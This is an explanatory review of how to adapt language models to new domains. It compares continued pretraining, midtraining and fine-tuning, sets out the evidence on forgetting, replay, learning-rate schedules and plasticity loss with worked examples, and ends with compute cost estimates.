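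*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can keep predicting new text, and found a more favourable result for continued pretraining. The researchers pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first of 114 web snapshots, which ran from May 2013 to July 2024, then updated it on each later snapshot in turn. They compared it with models retrained from scratch about every two years. The best overall schedule mixed in older text and gradually lowered the learning rate.

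On text from the month of its latest update, the updated model's loss was on average 0.016 higher than that of the reference, a model retrained on all the data up to July 2024. The periodically retrained models' loss was 0.037 higher than the reference, because they were often out of date. On older text, the two approaches were almost equal. On text from months after its latest update, the updated model's loss was on average 0.154 higher than the reference, which gives an idea of how much worse a model does on new text if nobody updates it.

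The whole series of retrained models took 2.6 times as much computation as the updates. But by the end, the updated model had trained on 440 billion tokens, about twice as many as the last retrained model. When Li and colleagues halved the updated model's budget, it did worse than the retrained series on both current and older text. The updated model's advantage is that it builds on its earlier training instead of starting from scratch, as each retrained model does.

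How much recent text helps also depends on the subject. Recent text was most useful for the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016. For mathematics questions, web pages from before 2016 were more useful, so mixing in older text helped.

Luu and colleagues mostly tested a different kind of change from Li and colleagues. In the party task, the relationship between a text and its label had changed, which labelled examples show directly. In *TiC-LM*, the text itself had changed, and training on new text directly improves its prediction. Luu and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicted tweets better when its continued pretraining used tweets from a nearby year, but its party classifications barely improved. Scale may also contribute to the contrast, since GPT-2 is a small, early model and its updates used far less text.

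Neither study tested whether a model could answer questions about recent events. Li and colleagues came closest by measuring how well their models predicted names in Wikipedia passages that had changed. On current passages, the updated model's loss was 0.027 above the reference, against 0.035 for the retrained series. But performance on a given month's passages often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's snapshot. Li and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's changes may appear late in web snapshots. Another possible reason is that a new fact appears on only a few pages at first, and the model learns it properly only after many more pages repeat it.

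## When in training should domain text be introduced?

Fine-tuning and continued pretraining both begin after general pretraining, but someone who trains a model from scratch can also mix the domain text into pretraining itself. In experiments on models of up to 3 billion parameters, this gave slightly better results than saving the same text for the end, unless there was so little of it that training repeated it too often. A common explanation is that models become less able to learn as training continues, but overfitting and falling learning rates can explain much of the same evidence.

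### The same text, early or late

The most direct test is *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, a DatologyAI study of chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. DatologyAI pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Some runs used only general web text, while others took between 0.1% and 5% of their tokens from one of the domain sets, which had about 300 million tokens each. At 5%, or 10 billion tokens, the model trained on the set about 33 times during pretraining. Every model then went through continued pretraining on the domain set alone, which DatologyAI calls "finetuning".

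The table shows how much the models with early exposure gained over those without it.

| Domain | Reduction in final domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The third column shows how many times fewer pretraining tokens models with early exposure needed to match the best result of models without it. In the last column, 100% means that a 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure did as well as a 3-billion-parameter model without it, which happened only for proofs.

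The loss reductions are small. If the loss were 2, a 2% reduction would be 0.04, which would raise the typical probability of the correct token by about 4%. The token savings column describes the same improvement, but it looks larger there because the loss falls very slowly late in pretraining, so a gain of a few hundredths can take many billions of tokens.

Some of the benefit carried over to benchmarks. Early exposure raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on four-choice mathematics problems and up to 4 on four-choice music theory questions, and it helped in most of the settings tested. The researchers reported the best score from several final training runs, which makes differences of this size less certain. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that pretraining data matters.

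The researchers think early exposure works mainly by reducing overfitting. When a model trained only on domain text, its held-out loss started to rise after about five passes. During pretraining, dozens of passes over the same text did less harm, presumably because most of each batch was general text. Even a model that had already trained on the music set 33 times overfitted less in the final phase than one training on it for the first time. Mixing 10% or 20% general text into the final phase slowed overfitting but did not close the gap.

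Early exposure should matter most when the rest of the pretraining data contains little that resembles the domain. The researchers tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with 160-million-parameter models. As they cut ordinary Japanese text from 10% to 0.1% of the general pretraining text, the benefit of including translated sentence pairs early rose from about 2% to 5%.

The benefit for a new domain is harder to predict. Five standard measures of the distance between two bodies of text tracked the gains closely in the Japanese experiment, but did much worse across chemistry, music and proofs. By one of these measures, music was the closest to web text, although it gained the most. The only measure that put the three domains in the right order was an ordinary model's loss on each domain after its final training, and with only three domains, that could easily be luck.

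### When repetition starts to hurt

DatologyAI's researchers describe the trade-off with a formula for the held-out loss on domain text after T tokens of pretraining:

L(held-out) = [A T^(−a) + C] + B T^b

The part in brackets is the training loss on domain text, which falls toward C. The last term is the gap between that loss and the loss on held-out domain text, which grows as the model memorises its training examples. All the constants except A depend on the share of domain text in the mixture.

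Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the held-out loss is 1 + T^(−0.5) + 0.005 T^0.5, where T is the number of tokens in billions. The loss is 1.177 at 50 billion tokens, falls to its minimum of 1.141 at 200 billion, and rises back to 1.177 at 800 billion. If B, the coefficient 0.005, doubles to 0.01 and nothing else changes, the minimum moves to 100 billion tokens. In reality, a larger share of domain text also makes the training loss fall faster, so the best share depends on the length of the run.

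The music experiments followed this pattern. A 10% share was best for runs of under 30 billion tokens, but the best share fell to 5% and then 2% as runs got longer. The formula, fitted only to runs with shares of up to 5%, correctly predicted that the 10% run would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

Small datasets reach this point much sooner. In repeat experiments with 30 million and 3 million tokens of music, early exposure still helped in both cases after 40 billion tokens of pretraining. In runs of 120 billion tokens or more, the benefit shrank and could become a loss. Even if music makes up only 0.1% of a 200-billion-token run, the model reads a 3-million-token set about 67 times.

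For the 30-million-token music set, adding the music late worked better than mixing it in from the start. Training used only general text for the first 180 billion tokens, then included 1% music for the last 20 billion, which repeated the set about seven times. With the 3-million-token set, the model overfitted even when the music was added late, because the same schedule repeated that set 67 times.

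Many organisations have no more text than that. A hospital with 3 million tokens of notes would probably need to expand them first, for example with varied rewrites like EntiGraph's. However, the DatologyAI experiments didn't test rewritten text.

### Mixing code into pretraining

Liu and colleagues tested the early use of a large related corpus rather than the fine-tuning data itself. They pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens in total, then fine-tuned them on small task datasets, including one of 5,000 Python code samples. The table shows the 160-million-parameter model's losses after fine-tuning on the Python samples.

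| Training before fine-tuning | Loss on Python | Loss on general web text |
|---|---|---|
| General text only | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| Continued pretraining (all code from 83 billion tokens) | 2.219 | 5.369 |
| Midtraining (20% code from 12.6 billion tokens) | 2.134 | 5.079 |

Midtraining improved the Python loss almost twice as much as continued pretraining did and left the model better at general text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, midtraining on code lowered the Python loss by 13%, from 2.174 to 1.888. This gain is far larger than those in the DatologyAI study, probably because the model was trained on billions of tokens of code that the general run lacked. The gain depended heavily on the type of text, since midtraining the same model on mathematics or general instructions changed its Python loss by at most 0.001.

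However, the comparison with continued pretraining doesn't show whether midtraining did better because it started earlier or because it kept general text in the mixture. Midtraining didn't do better by using more code, since it included only about 23 billion tokens of code and continued pretraining included about 45 billion. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison only on the two smallest models, and in the 70-million-parameter model, midtraining beat continued pretraining by just 0.026 on Python.

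The learning rate differed as well. In these runs, it followed a cosine curve from 0.0003 down to nearly zero, so by 83 billion tokens it had fallen to about a third of its peak. A model learns less from the same text when the learning rate is lower.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues independently varied when code was introduced and the share of code. A share of 80% gave the best results of all when introduced early, but did much worse than a share of 10% when introduced at 105 billion tokens.

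Using a larger share of code did not make up for introducing it later. Python loss got worse going from 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens to 20% at 63 billion and 30% at 84 billion, even though the two later runs contained more code in total. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have a "plasticity window" during which their representations are still easy to change. By 105 billion tokens, though, the learning rate was only about a tenth of its peak, which could explain why late code helps less. It doesn't explain why a larger share of late code does harm, so the abrupt change of data may itself be a problem.

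Liu and colleagues also used CKA to compare representations of code before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the final layer less in models that had gone through midtraining. The fine-tuned models ended up similar to one another with or without midtraining, so midtraining seems to have made part of the necessary change earlier. The effect was weaker on general web text, and its size is hard to judge without a comparison between random seeds, like the one Touchent and de la Clergerie made.

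### Why a better start could reduce forgetting

Liu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why midtraining might reduce forgetting. Let P(θ) be the loss on general text for a model with weights θ, and D(θ) the loss on the fine-tuning data. Each fine-tuning step moves the weights against the gradient of D, with learning rate η:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇D(θₖ)

Assume that the gradient of P changes by at most L times the distance moved. A step s then raises P by at most ∇P·s + (L/2)‖s‖². Substituting the fine-tuning step for s gives

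P(θₖ₊₁) − P(θₖ) ≤ −η ∇P(θₖ)·∇D(θₖ) + (Lη²/2)‖∇D(θₖ)‖²

Adding this up over all the steps leaves the total forgetting on the left, because the intermediate values of P cancel. If η is small enough, each step also lowers D by at least (η/2)‖∇D(θₖ)‖². The squared gradients therefore add up to at most 2(D(θ₀) − D*)/η, where D* is the lowest possible loss on the fine-tuning data. The result is

forgetting ≤ −η Σ ∇P(θₖ)·∇D(θₖ) + Lη(D(θ₀) − D*)

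The first term measures alignment, and is negative when the training steps that help with the new data mostly help with general text too. The second term measures effort, or how much the model still has to improve on the new data. Midtraining on related text reduces this effort by lowering D(θ₀).

An example with a single weight, θ, shows how much each term contributes. Let the loss on general text be P = θ²/2 and the loss on domain text be D = (θ − 1)²/2, so that L = 1. The model starts at θ = 0, where P is zero, and fine-tuning with η = 0.1 takes it to θ = 1. P rises by 0.5, which is the forgetting. The alignment term is 0.474 and the effort term is only 0.05, so the bound is their sum, 0.524. A smaller learning rate would shrink the effort term further. A lower starting loss therefore helps mostly if it also makes the rest of the path shorter or less harmful to general text.

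The bound also leaves out any forgetting that happens before fine-tuning. If midtraining first moved the weight to 0.5, fine-tuning would cause only 0.375 of forgetting, but midtraining would already have caused 0.125, so the total would be the same. A real model has many weights, so midtraining may find values that suit both kinds of text, and the general text in the mixture pushes the weights toward those values. This seems to have happened with code, because the midtrained 160-million-parameter model finished with a lower loss on general text than the model that had seen only general text before fine-tuning.

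### How early exposure survives later fine-tuning

DatologyAI's models read the domain text many times in pretraining. The benefit looks different when a model reads it at most once, as Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found. They used three stages:

1. Pretrain a model with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, with anything from none of a music dataset to one full pass over it mixed in.
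2. Train the model on the music dataset until its held-out loss stops improving.
3. Fine-tune the model on chemistry, and measure how much it has forgotten about music.

Early exposure made almost no difference to the music loss immediately after the second stage, the music training, but after the third stage the models with more early exposure had forgotten less. DatologyAI's immediate gains may therefore depend on repeating the text many times in pretraining, since shares of 1% to 5% meant 7 to 33 passes.

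Feng and colleagues also ran a version that trained every model on the music data exactly once, so using more of it in pretraining left less for the second stage. Moving music into pretraining made the model worse at music right after the second stage, but better at it after the chemistry training. The best time to introduce the text therefore depends on whether anyone will train the model further. Across several combinations of data, some of them tested on models with 1 billion parameters, early exposure gave better trade-offs between learning the last task and remembering the earlier one.

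Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of a feature is a product of two weights, ab. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither can change. A feature useful only for music therefore stays at zero if pretraining never includes music. Later training on music has to alter features that the model shares with other subjects, and training on chemistry then overwrites them. If pretraining includes some music, the model learns a separate music feature, which training on chemistry doesn't change.

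Weights in real networks are rarely exactly zero, so late training can create new features, though perhaps slowly. Still, the theory fits the experiments by Yang and Park, in which models that had formed two separate maps of the world in pretraining didn't merge them when later trained on the missing statements.

### Do models become harder to adapt?

If long pretraining makes models harder to change, that would be a further reason to introduce domain text early. The best-known evidence comes from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), in which Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on school science questions than the 2.3-trillion-token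 copy.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

They explain this with a linear model that learns its features in order of size, largest first. Learning a feature of size σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise of size γ then disturbs that feature, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ in a network of width d. Learning the feature therefore lowers the noisy model's loss only if σ is greater than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.5. A feature of size 1 lowers the loss by 1 and the noise adds back 0.5, but a feature of size 0.2 lowers it by only 0.04 and the noise adds 0.1. Long pretraining adds ever smaller features, so at some point the noisy model gets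 worse while the undisturbed one still improves.

Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the effect could still appear with longer training.

The cause may be the falling learning rate rather than the number of tokens. The OLMo copies came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later copies had also trained at lower rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling rate makes models fragile by allowing greater sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upward around the current weights. On a simple curve with sharpness s and learning rate η, each training step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηs. Training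 is stable only if s is below 2/η, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate allows the model to settle somewhere ten times sharper. A later fine-tuning step of the same size then does more damage. They acknowledge that nobody has proved that language models follow this rule.

Experiments that change the learning-rate schedule give this explanation some support. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a clearly worse pretraining loss (by 0.127) than the best model with a falling rate, but it scored 1.1 points higher on average after fine-tuning. The advantage was only 0.3 points with 1 billion parameters.

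How well a model adapts depends on the weight decay used in pretraining, as well as on how long it was pretrained. Weight decay pulls all the weights toward zero during training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models of up to 4 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained with more weight decay than usual.

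These studies mostly concern fragility rather than plasticity loss, which in the strict sense means that a model learns new data more slowly or less well than it used to. A fragile model may learn new material easily but lose old abilities in the process. Rofin and colleagues even describe overtrained models as more plastic.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) directly measured how training on a series of languages affects a model's ability to learn another. They trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. The larger models at first learned Vietnamese faster with each cycle, because practice with other languages helped, but eventually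 every model began to learn it more slowly. A falling learning rate can't explain the slowdown, because the rate was the same for each language apart from a short warm-up. Abrupt switching between languages isn't the only cause either, because three small models also slowed down when trained on all eight languages mixed together.

Larger models held out longer. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the slowdown begins after N blocks of 5 billion tokens, where

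N = 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.83

The formula, which excludes the embedding table from the parameter count, gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, and roughly 80 trillion for one with 100 billion. The last figure is more than most models are trained on. The largest model in the experiment had only 314 million parameters, so these estimates extrapolate far beyond the tested sizes. The 1.8 trillion figure is near the point where OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune, but this may be a coincidence because the two studies measured different things.

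This kind of plasticity loss probably can't explain why adding code late did so little in Liu and colleagues' experiments. For their 160-million-parameter model, the formula predicts the slowdown at more than 200 billion tokens, but the run ended at 128 billion. The low learning rate is a more likely cause. It can't explain DatologyAI's results, though, because those runs stopped a tenth of the way through a 2-trillion-token schedule, when the rate was still close to its peak. Overfitting is a better explanation for those results.

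### Evidence from larger models

No published experiment appears to have compared early and late use of the same domain text in a model with more than 3 billion parameters. DatologyAI found that the benefit for music grew with model size up to that size, and attributes the growth to larger models memorising small datasets more easily.

The closest test at a larger scale used worked answers to questions instead of domain text. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens. In some runs, 20% of the tokens were questions and answers about mathematics, code and science. All the models were then fine-tuned similarly on reasoning examples, followed by reinforcement learning. The models with early reasoning data stayed ahead throughout, and their lead reached 19% on the hardest tests. The model without early data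 did not catch up even with more fine-tuning.

This shows that a late stage of ordinary size couldn't replace the early data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The models with early data had probably seen far more reasoning text in total, since 20% of 1 trillion tokens is 200 billion, while the fine-tuning set had 4.8 million examples. Adding a small set of high-quality answers to a large, varied set during pretraining made little difference at first but produced a gain of about 4% after fine-tuning, which resembles the delayed benefit that Feng and colleagues found.

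## How much general ability is lost, and does replay prevent it?

Further training can undo a large part of what a model learned in pretraining, and replay prevents most of that damage with little loss of performance in the new domain. For up to a few tens of millions of tokens of new text, 1% replay is roughly enough. For hundreds of billions of tokens, about half of the forgetting can remain with 1% replay, and developers use far more.

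### Why new text raises the old loss

Forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on the original distribution, depends on how far training moves the weights and in which direction. Pretraining leaves the weights near a low point of the loss on general text, where some directions are steep and others almost flat. Suppose this loss depends on two weights, both of which start at zero:

P = (θ₁² + 0.01θ₂²) / 2

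Moving θ₁ to 1 raises P by 0.5, but moving θ₂ to 1 raises it by only 0.005. Let the loss on the new text be D = (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)² / 2, so that any two weights adding up to 1 fit it perfectly. Training on the new text alone changes both weights equally and ends at 0.5 and 0.5, where P is 0.126. With 1% replay, a long enough run ends near 0.01 and 0.99, where P is 0.005 and D is still almost zero. Because all pairs that add up to 1 fit the new text equally well, even a little replay is enough to determine which pair the run ends near.

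A little replay prevents much less forgetting when fitting the new text unavoidably conflicts with keeping the old abilities. For example, if only θ₁ = 1 fits the new text, 1% replay stops θ₁ at 0.99 and prevents just 2% of the forgetting.

In real models, the two kinds of text conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative. Liu and colleagues' bound on forgetting includes the same dot product.

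### A formula for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured forgetting in 1,500 training runs. They used five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and 12 domains, with 300,000 to 30 million tokens of raw text from each. Between 0% and 5% of the training mixture was pretraining text, and they took each model at the point where its loss on held-out domain text was lowest. They call this finetuning, though the raw text makes it closer to continued pretraining on a very small corpus. Their formula is

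L(after) = L(before) + A D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

Both losses are measured on pretraining text. N is the number of parameters, D the number of distinct domain tokens and p the share of replay data. The other symbols are constants fitted to each domain. Forgetting shrinks with N and grows with D, because a larger dataset allows more training before the model overfits. In the formula, replay has the same effect as making the model 1 + Bp times larger.

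For a set of mathematics problems, A = 389, B = 9,135, α = 0.74, β = 0.44 and E = 0.06. If the largest model trains on 30 million tokens without replay, the middle term is 0.14 and the loss on general text rises by 0.20. With 1% replay, 1 + Bp is about 92, which reduces the middle term by a factor of 28, so the loss rises by 0.065. For the smallest model, the calculated rise is 1.82 without replay and 0.12 with it.

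Most of the remaining 0.065 is the constant E, which has little to do with mathematics. Bethune and colleagues point out that further training on pretraining text alone would also raise the loss, because they fine-tuned at a higher learning rate than the one used at the end of pretraining. The formula's average error for this domain is 0.7% of the loss, or about 0.02 if the loss is 3, so the third decimal isn't reliable.

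### Longer runs need more replay

The 1% rule fails for large corpora. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining a 405-million-parameter model on German web pages. The model had first been pretrained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mainly English collection, after which its loss on the Pile was 2.17. Each German run used 200 billion tokens, including replay, so more replay meant less German.

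| Replay share | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |

A replay share of 1% prevented 53% of the forgetting, and 25% prevented 88% while raising the German loss by 0.05. When the new text was also English, forgetting was 0.27 without replay and 0.06 with 5% replay. So the change of language explains part of the need for more replay. Run length probably explains much of the rest, since these runs were thousands of times longer than those of Bethune and colleagues.

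Replay uses computation that could go into a larger model. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two options on models of up to 6 billion parameters, trained on several languages in turn with 100 billion tokens of each. Replay at 25% was a better use of computation than a larger model, but increasing it to 50% was not.

Current training mixtures can be mostly general text. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 55-billion-token run that is meant to improve mathematics and code but is 82% general text.

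### Raising and lowering the learning rate

Most developers lower the learning rate to a small value by the end of pretraining, so anyone who continues training must decide whether to raise it again. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a model kept at the final rate forgot the least but also learned the least from the new German text. Raising the rate tenfold, back to its pretraining peak, and then gradually lowering it again gave much better results on the new text but caused more forgetting. A higher peak increased both effects. With replay added, this schedule roughly matched the average loss of a model retrained from scratch on all the old and new text. The same was true of a 10-billion-parameter model when both datasets were English.

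Judging by the constant E, raising the learning rate itself causes some forgetting. Starting from a copy of the model saved before its learning rate fell can avoid this. DeepSeek did so in 2024, with 30% replay, when it trained a coding model on 6 trillion more tokens. Few outsiders can do the same, because developers usually publish only the final weights.

The best peak rate also depends on the model and the length of the run. Zhou and colleagues estimate it without trying many rates on the full-sized model:

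1. Train small models on the new mixture, and record how the best learning rate changes with the amount of computation.
2. Measure the large model's loss on the mixture, and work out how much computation a model trained from scratch would need to reach it.
3. Add the computation planned for the new run.
4. Read off the best learning rate for that total.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, this gave a learning rate of 0.00005 and an average test score of 51.3. A rate of 0.00003 scored 51.0, while 0.0005 scored 47.6. A slightly low rate therefore reduces the score very little, but a rate ten times too high can reduce it by more than the training raises it.

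### The stability gap

Test scores can fall early in a training run even while the model is learning the domain. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of medical web text. Its accuracy on medical questions dropped over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting level, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text about medical terms fell steadily. The temporary drop in accuracy is called the stability gap, a term from research on image models.

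Guo and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the gradient into a part that teaches new material and a part that preserves old skills, such as following instructions. The second part is close to zero at first, just as P is flat at the starting point in the two-weight example, and it grows only once the old skills have deteriorated. Scores on common-sense questions also dipped and recovered, which fits the explanation. But the medical run had no deliberate replay, so it isn't clear what would have restored the old skills. The medical web pages may have been varied enough to do it. A sudden rise in the learning rate can also cause a temporary setback. Ibrahim and colleagues saw loss spike briefly when they skipped the gradual warm-up.

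Guo and colleagues shortened the drop by training several times on the best 5 billion tokens instead of once on all 50 billion, and by matching the pretraining data mixture. Medical accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.7% with 40% of the original training budget. Anyone who judges a long run by its question scores after the first few billion tokens may give up on it too soon.

### Averaging with the original model

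Another remedy comes after training. The user averages each weight of the adapted model with the same weight in the original:

θ(merged) = (1 − w) θ(original) + w θ(adapted)

Merging the original and adapted models can work well because forgetting grows slowly at first. If both losses follow parabolas between the two models, with general-text loss lowest at the original and domain-text loss lowest at the adapted one, a merged model a fraction w of the way to the adapted one has w² of the forgetting and 1 − (1 − w)² of the gain. Halfway, it has a quarter of the forgetting and three quarters of the gain. Real losses may not follow parabolas, and if the loss is high between the two models, the merged model can be worse than either.

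The evidence is mixed on whether averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's reduces forgetting. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the technique, describes this use as common but less systematically studied than others. It cites a case in which averaging restored a language model's ability to follow instructions after fine-tuning on bioacoustic (animal sound) tasks. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that averaging did not reliably reduce forgetting.

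*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment* applies the same idea during training. Every 500 steps, its method moves the weights 90% of the way back to where they were 500 steps earlier. In theory, this favours weights for which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions. Combined with replay, the method made learning more stable with almost no extra overhead.

### Does replay also help with the new domain?

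Replay can lower loss on the target data when those data are scarce. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) pretrained 150-million-parameter models on general web text, then trained them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Replay lowered the loss on held-out target text in all three cases. Without it, a model would have needed between 1.09 and 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss, with code gaining least. The benefit disappeared for code when 75% of the target data had already appeared in pretraining.

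Kotha and Liang also tested 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Replay improved accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by up to 2% on questions in Basque. They suggest that replay steadies the first few training steps and reduces overfitting to a small sample. If replay makes up a share ρ of the training data, keeping the same amount of target training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, or twice as many at 50%. The extra steps are practical for a small fine-tuning set, but not always for a long run.

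Replay may add little when there is more target data. In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) adapted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to five domains with about 225 million tokens each. The table shows the loss on held-out domain text.

| Method | Python | Computer science | Biomedicine | News | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 1.50 | 3.04 | 2.66 | 2.63 | 3.37 |
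| Original model, no adaptation | 1.46 | 2.87 | 2.61 | 2.59 | 3.56 |
| Training on domain text only | 0.80 | 2.56 | 2.36 | 2.01 | 2.96 |
| Domain text with replay | 0.79 | 2.55 | 2.36 | 1.99 | 2.96 |
| Ambient SFT | 0.70 | 2.54 | 2.35 | 1.68 | 2.96 |

Models trained from scratch did worse than the unadapted general model in four of the five domains. Adding replay to domain training improved results by at most 0.02.

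Ambient SFT, their own method, needs no pretraining text. It resembles the self-distillation of Kaplan and colleagues, with the original model as the teacher, but compares the two models' predictions at a raised temperature T:

L = L(next) + λ KL(teacher at temperature T, model at temperature T)

Raising the temperature flattens a model's predictions. At T = 2.5, token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.71 and 0.29. The adapted model therefore only has to roughly match the teacher, and can still become more confident about domain text. At very high T, the penalty vanishes. Daras and colleagues estimate that their method makes training about 1.1 times slower. The gains were large for Python and news but negligible elsewhere, and on Python they grew as the dataset shrank.

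### Which method forgets more for what it gains?

No published experiment appears to have compared forgetting after fine-tuning and continued pretraining when both gave the same model an equal gain on the target. Harmon and colleagues come closest, having studied nearly 30 combinations of published models and training methods. They count the questions a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it, then subtract the number expected from lucky guesses. In an average score, gains on other questions would mask these losses.

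By this count, continued pretraining on code or mathematics and ordinary instruction tuning both caused low to moderate forgetting, and larger models forgot less. Instruction tuning also improved mathematics scores, whereas continued pretraining rarely helped outside its own domain. Some of the knowledge counted as forgotten may still be in the model. For example, a coding model might answer a question about an American president and then continue writing code, which makes its answer hard to extract.

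The results of Biderman and colleagues give a rough estimate of the general ability lost when Llama-2-7B is fully trained. Each point that instructions added to the target score over raw text came with a loss of about 0.56 general points for code and 0.15 for mathematics. But the instructions resembled the target tests, which favors fine-tuning, and some scores come from different points in training.

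Either method can cause several times more or less forgetting depending on how it is run. In the English experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, continued pretraining without replay raised loss on the old data by 1.35 for every 1 it cut from loss on the new data. With 5% replay, the increase was only 0.32. Daras and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 21,000 instruction examples. Ordinary fine-tuning gained 21 points on instruction following and lost an average of 6.5 on seven other tests, or 0.31 per point gained. Ambient SFT gained only 15.5 points but lost 0.5, or about 0.035 per point. Forgetting therefore probably depends less on the choice between raw text and labelled examples than on whether something in the training keeps the model near its original behaviour.

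Even a heavily adapted model may lose very little overall. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, adapted the open model Qwen3.5-397B to law, tax and journalism. They updated all the weights and took measures to limit forgetting at each training stage. The finished model averaged 78.4 on legal tests, up from 73.3, and 76.7 on general tests, up from 73.5. Without one test of long documents, the general average rises by only 0.9 points. Coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

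### When a specialised model can afford to forget

Some tasks don't require general ability. If a model only sorts bug reports into fixed categories, it can lose its knowledge of history without anyone noticing. Bethune and colleagues note that not every user needs a large general model for simple tasks. A team can also keep the original model for other requests, which is especially easy with a LoRA adapter because the original weights stay unchanged. Even when general ability doesn't matter, replay may be worthwhile if the target data are scarce, since it can improve performance on the target task.

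General ability can be part of the target task, as it is for an assistant that talks to patients or clients. Harmon and colleagues argue that specialised models still have to explain their results to all kinds of people and meet safety standards. The medical model in Guo and colleagues' experiment also got worse at medical questions while its general skills were weakened. Preserving general ability is also useful when a specialised model will be used on unfamiliar text, because a loss that doesn't show on one hospital's notes may matter at the next hospital.

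## How can one choose between them, and what does each cost?

Continued pretraining can take a hundred times as much computation as fine-tuning. But for a model with 8 billion parameters, that computation still costs little compared with labelled examples, engineers' time and any later training the team has to repeat. It therefore makes sense to find out what the model gets wrong, fine-tune it, and try a small amount of continued pretraining before paying for a large one.

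### Counting operations

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights and takes about twice as many. The total is therefore

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with three passes over 50 million tokens of examples (150 million tokens in all) takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁸) = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Continued pretraining of the same model on 20 billion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁰, about 130 times as many.

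Both methods cost fairly little money. An H100, a common data-centre chip, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, roughly 40% of its rated speed. At that speed, fine-tuning would take 5 hours on one chip and continued pretraining about 670. At an assumed $3 an hour, they would cost $15 and about $2,000. Real projects also pay for failed and repeated runs. The adaptation experiments on Llama models in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) took about 800 hours on H100s.

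The cost grows in proportion to model size, so continued pretraining of a 400-billion-parameter model on the same text would cost about $100,000. Some large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward the estimate. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Cursor adapted one such model, Kimi K2.5, to programming. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active, so each training token takes four times as many operations as in the 8-billion-parameter model.

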